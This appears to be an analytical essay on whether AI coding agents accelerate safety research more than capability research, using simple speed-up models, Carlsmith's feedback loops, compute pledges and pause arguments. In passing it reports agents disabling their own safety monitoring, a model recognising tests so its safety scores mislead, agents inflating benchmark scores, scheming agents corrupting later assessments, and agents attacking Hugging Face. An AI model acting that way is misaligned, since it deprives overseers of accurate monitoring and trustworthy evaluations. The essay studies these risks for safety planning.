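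Carlsmith thinks the first agents able to do expert-level safety research may not be schemers, and that researchers might be able to detect and prevent scheming. As a last resort, they could use suspect agents only for work that people can check very strictly. Carlsmith calls this very dangerous and would do it only until researchers could rule out scheming. The institute's step-by-step plan depends on ruling out scheming at the start, because a scheming agent could corrupt the assessment of every later agent.

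An agent can also weaken safeguards without any long-term plan. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its safety monitoring in two cases while following routine instructions, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### What checking costs

Anthropic describes the search for fixes to alignment failures as a slow loop in which researchers propose a method, run the experiment and check that the fix works in new situations without damaging the model. Agents can take over the first two steps. If people still do the checking, that step limits the time saved, as code review does when agents write code.

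Suppose a study would take a researcher 40 hours. An agent does it without help, but a person needs ten hours to check the result, and half the studies turn out to be unusable. Each usable study then costs 20 hours of human time, so the researcher gets twice as much done, not four times as much. In general,

speed-up = q / c,

where q is the share of results that survive checking and c is the checking time as a share of the time the work would have taken by hand. If checking took 24 hours, a usable study would cost 48 hours, and the researcher would do better to work alone. The formula is a little unfair to agents, because human studies also need checking and sometimes fail.

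Work with a reliable score takes much less time to check than to produce, which is one reason agents' successes in safety research have come on problems of this kind. Conceptual work may take almost as long to check as to write, because the checker has to follow a new argument closely enough to find its flaw.

Developers can lower c by having other agents check the work, as Anthropic did when it used a copy of Claude to enforce the rules on its Claude researchers. This takes little human time, but the reviewer may share the researcher's blind spots. Better tools could help people check faster. One reader of the institute's summary has built prototypes that record each study's hypothesis in advance, let a person repeat the experiment with one click, and show which studies use the same data or assumptions. If a dataset turned out to be faulty, people could then see which studies to doubt. So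 far, the reader hasn't found any version useful enough to replace their usual way of working with agents.

Monitoring the agents themselves takes computation too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computation used during development. By Redwood Research's rough rule, a company with a fixed supply of chips would lose about 8 per cent of its research speed if every project needed 20 per cent more computation.

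Carlsmith suggests that agents could continue their research while people review the results as they appear and intervene only when they find a problem. Spot checks would make this manageable. If a tenth of 1,000 papers contained a flaw that reviewers could recognise, reading 30 at random would uncover at least one case about 96 per cent of the time. Even reading all 1,000 papers might not reveal a flaw that reviewers could not recognise.

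## Whether safety or capability gains more

Coding agents speed up both safety research and the work of making AI more powerful. Whether they help safety researchers depends on which kind of work gains more. Safety researchers could get twice as much done and still fall behind, and even sound safety research does little good if it comes too late.

### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help people build more capable AI systems, which are then better at helping. In the safety loop, people use AI systems they can already control to make stronger ones safe, then use the stronger ones on the next problem. Carlsmith pictures two rising lines, one for the most capable system that exists and one for the most capable system that developers could handle safely. The danger begins when the first line rises above the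 second.

The safety loop can prevent this by raising the safe level quickly or by helping people hold capability back. It therefore includes much more than alignment research, and much of that extra work is ordinary programming. AI could fix weaknesses in the world's software, which would make it harder for a rogue agent to spread. It could also forecast the risks of a planned model, or help build the technology for checking that other developers are keeping an agreement.

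The loops are connected because safety researchers use AI assistants that come from capability research. If developers stop making AI more capable, the assistants stop improving too. A commenter on the essay doubts that many projects would move only one of the two lines, and adds that every company has its own pair of lines.

Some researchers think the safety loop can't start, because AI systems will be unhelpful or unsafe until people have made radical progress on alignment without AI help. Carlsmith replies that it would be extremely foolish to give up on AI labour given the present evidence, partly because the alternative is a long global pause, which would be very hard to achieve.

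### A simple model

A model with invented numbers makes the question exact. Dangerous capability is T years away at today's pace of research. Automation makes capability work c times as fast, so the danger arrives after T/c years. During that time safety researchers work a times as fast as they do today. By the time the danger arrives, they have completed

(T/c) × a = T × a/c

years' worth of safety work, measured at today's pace. With T = 10 and c = 3, the danger arrives in three years and four months.

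| Safety speed-up (a) | Safety work done in time | Change from no automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7 years' worth | −3.3 |
| 3 | 10 years' worth | 0 |
| 4 | 13.3 years' worth | +3.3 |

In this model, automation helps only if a is greater than c. In the first row, safety researchers are twice as productive but still finish a third less work in time. Only reliable results should count towards a, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives reasons to expect hidden errors. If a third of the results are wrong, an apparent a of 3 is really 2.

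The model also assumes that agents can speed up all safety work. If a share h of it takes as long as ever, a can't exceed 1/h, by Amdahl's law. With c = 3, safety can keep up only if less than a third of its work can't be sped up. Faster work elsewhere can't make up for some delays. An idea that needs six years of thought and argument to mature can do so within ten years, but not within three and a third. Institutions impose similar delays. Anthropic points out that more intelligence can't make elections happen sooner than a constitution allows.

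Other safety work can't begin yet because it needs stronger models. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues against a race to build human-level AI, but first gives two reasons for this: findings about weak models may not apply to strong ones, and strong models could do some of the research themselves. If so, a slowdown today would delay part of the safety work too. But faster progress also leaves researchers less time with each level of model, half as much if the pace doubles.

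This makes the last stage before the danger especially important. Suppose a fifth of the safety work needs models that would appear only in the last two of the ten years. At first, automation speeds up both kinds of work by a factor of 1.5, but in the last stage it speeds up capability work sixfold and safety work threefold. Safety researchers complete nine of the ten years' worth of work overall, but because the last stage lasts only four months, they complete only half of the work that needed those models.

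Finally, companies can move people and computation from capability research to safety, or the reverse. If safety has 5 per cent of a company's resources, doubling its share takes only about 5 per cent of capability research's resources. If output grows in proportion to resources, a/c then rises 2.1-fold, and the 6.7 years' worth in the table becomes 14. Returns probably diminish, because a team does its best projects first. If output grows with the square root of resources, the result is 9.7 years' worth, which still makes up for nearly all of the loss.

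### Why automated coding could leave safety behind

Agents do best on problems with a score, and capability research has more of these than alignment research. Honesty and willingness to accept correction, for example, are hard to define well enough to score. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that automation will therefore speed up capability research much more than alignment research. Pachocki (2026) similarly writes in *An Alien Mind* that current algorithms generally improve models' easily measured skills faster than ones that are hard to quantify.

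Safety scores can also mislead in a way that capability scores usually don't. A model can behave well because it has recognised a test, but it can't solve a hard mathematics problem by pretending. Lermen cites Anthropic's examination of Claude Mythos Preview, in which measurements of the model's internal activity showed signs that it recognised it was being tested in 29 per cent of test transcripts, though it mentioned this in only about 1 per cent. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signal, misaligned behaviour became modestly more common.

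Lermen overstates how reliable capability scores are, since agents have inflated those too. But testers can detect the inflation by rerunning the program under their own control, whereas repeating a safety test doesn't help if the model recognises it every time.

The two fields also have to prove different kinds of claim. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts showing what a system can do with showing what nobody can make it do. A success rate of 99.9 per cent is excellent for a capability, but for safety the remaining 0.1 per cent matters most. If a model misbehaves in one situation in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 random trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. Agents can easily run that many, but attackers do not choose situations at random, and after release the model will meet conditions that no tester thought of.

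Capability research also attracts more investment, because better models bring in revenue. Carlsmith also worries that AI may be able to automate capability research well before it can automate safety research. In the model, c would then rise for a long period while a did not.

### Safety methods that raise capability

Some safety research has sped up AI progress. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then rewards the first model for answers that the second rates highly. Safety researchers wanted a way to teach goals that nobody could write as a formula. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* notes that the method, proposed in 2017, proved crucial five years later to making language models useful.

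Capability research has also helped safety research. Developers can now look for bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but only because capability researchers had trained models to reason in words. Pachocki gives both examples as evidence that concrete progress on alignment has usually been intertwined with general AI progress.

In the model, a safety project that also speeds up capability still helps if it raises a by a larger percentage than c. For example, if it raises a from 2 to 3 and c from 3 to 3.5, the safety work done in time grows from 6.7 to 8.6 years' worth, even though the danger arrives about six months sooner. The project would break even only if it raised c to 4.5. But a project that looks good by this measure can still hurt people whose work can't be hurried, such as those trying to pass a law or negotiate a treaty, because they lose those six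 months.

Alignment failures can also slow capability research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that they may be a bottleneck, since developers can't make good use of unsafe systems for automated research. Pachocki expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how far developers can trust their monitoring. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* treats this delay as a benefit, because if the first automated researchers try to deceive their evaluators and get caught, companies will find them useless and everyone will have more time to prepare.

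An agent's failures slow people down only when someone notices them. A company whose agent cheats openly has good reason to fix it or stop using it, but an agent that behaves well until the stakes are high would not slow anyone down. Commercial pressure therefore tends to produce progress on visible problems, which may be the less dangerous ones.

### Why automated coding could help safety more

Safety may instead gain more, because it is short of engineers and much of its engineering work has yet to be done. A small safety team may have several plausible ideas but only enough people to test one. When agents can build the tests and run the training, the team can try them all. Chen and colleagues showed that this can work for failures that already have benchmarks, though people have to revise the benchmarks as models improve and the old tasks become too easy.

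Capability progress also depends on something that programming doesn't supply. According to estimates that Lermen cites, the computing power available for AI doubles every seven months, and better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight. Together they double the effective computation every

1 / (1/7 + 1/8) ≈ 3.7 months.

If automation tripled the pace of algorithmic progress and hardware grew as before, the doubling time would fall to 1/(1/7 + 3/8), or about 1.9 months. Capability would then advance only about 1.93 times as fast. If automation also tripled the pace of safety research, the simple model would give 10 × 3/1.93, or about 15.5 years' worth of safety work in time.

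This estimate is probably too favourable to safety. Safety experiments on large models also need chips, which researchers have to compete for, and automation could eventually speed up hardware design as well. Still, the calculation shows that a and c can differ even when both groups of researchers gain equally.

The lag in invention might also give safety researchers time. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but could not disempower humanity, given sensible precautions. If agents remained excellent programmers and mediocre inventors for several years, developers might spend those years in the sweet spot, with large amounts of useful labour and people still in charge of research. Carlsmith isn't sure that it exists, because AI might become dangerous before it becomes helpful enough. Even if it does exist, companies might pass through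 it in a few months, or fail to get good safety work out of models capable of it.

Defence may be more urgent than research. Pachocki believes there is now a narrow window for using the best available models to secure critical computer systems, and he considers the need for defences the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. In a report on the essay, Kahn calls this argument circular, because the proposed answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. The objection is weaker for defences that existing models can build, because developers can repair software with the agents they already have.

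### What the gap between programming and invention changes

The two cases rest on different guesses about how much of each field is programming. Suppose agents do their share of the work ten times as fast as people would, and people do the rest at their usual speed. If the agents' share is 80 per cent in capability research and 60 per cent in safety research, Amdahl's law gives speedups of c = 3.6 and a = 2.2 respectively, and safety researchers complete 6.1 years' worth of work in time. If the shares are swapped, they complete 16.4 years' worth.

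Nobody seems to have measured these shares side by side, and the evidence is mixed. If capability progress depends on inventions like Muon, the agents' weakness at invention would keep c low. But if most progress comes from scaling systems up and fixing what breaks, as Anthropic argues, that weakness slows capability research less than the results on invention suggest.

Safety research also involves a lot of programming, but its hardest parts need the kind of judgement that agents lacked in the shadow evaluations. These include deciding what a well-aligned system should do and designing a test that a clever model can't recognise as a test. A company can sell a model without anyone understanding its inner workings, but ruling out hidden failures requires that understanding.

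Automated coding probably helps safety most with work that people already know how to specify, such as testing for known failures and securing software. It helps much less with the conceptual problems that may decide whether a far more capable system is safe. Where safety depends on those problems, current agents probably help capability more, because incremental engineering can keep improving models while the conceptual questions still need people to answer them.

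Closing the gap might not solve the problem. If agents could do all safety and capability research ten times as fast, a/c would return to 1 and safety researchers would get their full ten years' worth of work, but in one calendar year. People would have only that year to check the results and decide what to do about them.

### Changing what AI is good at

Differential acceleration means speeding up safety work more than capability work. It belongs to an older family of ideas about developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. One proposal is to train models in skills that safety research needs more than capability research does, such as forecasting or judging philosophical arguments.

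It is uncertain how narrow such training can be. Weighing two moral principles has little to do with designing an optimizer, but agents are bad at both conceptual safety work and open-ended capability research partly because they reason poorly when nobody can check the answer quickly. A general method for fixing this would help both fields. A collection of expert judgements on alignment questions would probably advance capability less than a new training technique that works for any subject.

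Developers already make choices of this kind. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research with extra effort but prioritizes recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research. That priority covers both capability and safety, since a good automated researcher can work on either.

*Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* proposes building benchmarks for properties such as honesty, so that automated researchers have better safety targets by the time agents can optimise almost anything. The benchmarks would have to withstand very strong attempts to game them. Testers could, for example, plant weaknesses in a programming task and see whether the model exploits them. But to catch a superhuman model that cheats, they would need traps of superhuman complexity and realism, and they would probably need trustworthy AI to build them. The essay therefore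 recommends a process for continually making new tests instead of a fixed set.

### Reserving computation

A company could also set aside part of its computing power for safety. Outsiders could in principle check this, and the earlier calculation suggests that even a modest shift could have a large effect when safety starts from a small share. But such promises are easy to break. OpenAI committed 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to its Superalignment team, which aimed to build an automated alignment researcher. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that the company never kept this commitment, and it disbanded the team in 2024.

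A company that pledges computation to safety research could count work that makes its assistant more obedient and more profitable, and meet its quota without addressing the harder problems. For the pledge to be useful, the company would have to specify which work qualifies and let someone outside the company look at the records.

### Slowing or pausing

The most direct way to reduce *c* is to slow capability research. In the simple model, a one-year pause adds *a* years of safety work, so it is worth more once agents are good at that work. If *a* is 1.2 today and 4 later on, the same pause adds more than three times as much safety work later. Carlsmith sees this as a reason to save a limited willingness to pause for the sweet spot. But early slowdowns may not use up that willingness, because they could give companies and governments practice and make later slowdowns easier. Carlsmith also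 grants that people have good reason to distrust anyone who races toward dangerous capabilities and promises to stop at the last moment.

OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that it does not yet know how to reach aligned, full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it can't assume safety will keep pace with capability. It promised to slow or stop development if it could not safeguard its systems well enough. In July it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. During and just after the pause, it used most of the computation still going to this training on Astra-class models to test security and safety improvements. Computation shifted to other models in August, which showed that restricting one model can leave the overall pace of research almost unchanged unless the restriction also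 covers how the chips are used.

Pachocki goes further than the company's statement, arguing in the essay that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards that developers must meet before they continue. Independent auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce them.

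Anthropic wants a verifiable pause to be possible, and expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded companies in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Verification would be difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and uses chips that have many other purposes. Arms-control treaties have solved comparable problems, but the necessary inspections and trust took decades to build. One company could pause immediately on its own, but Anthropic thinks this would mainly change which company leads.

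The value of verification depends on what the competitors want. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lay out the reasoning of those who favour a race. Two countries get 3 points each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so a promise to hold back is worthless unless someone can enforce it, even though both countries would prefer that neither raced.

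Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these payoffs because a race also endangers the winner, for example through loss of control of the AI or a preventive war. If the danger is large enough, a country does worse by racing alone than it would if both countries held back, so it has reason to race only if it expects its rival to race. Reliable inspections could then be enough to keep both from racing, since each could see that the other was holding back.
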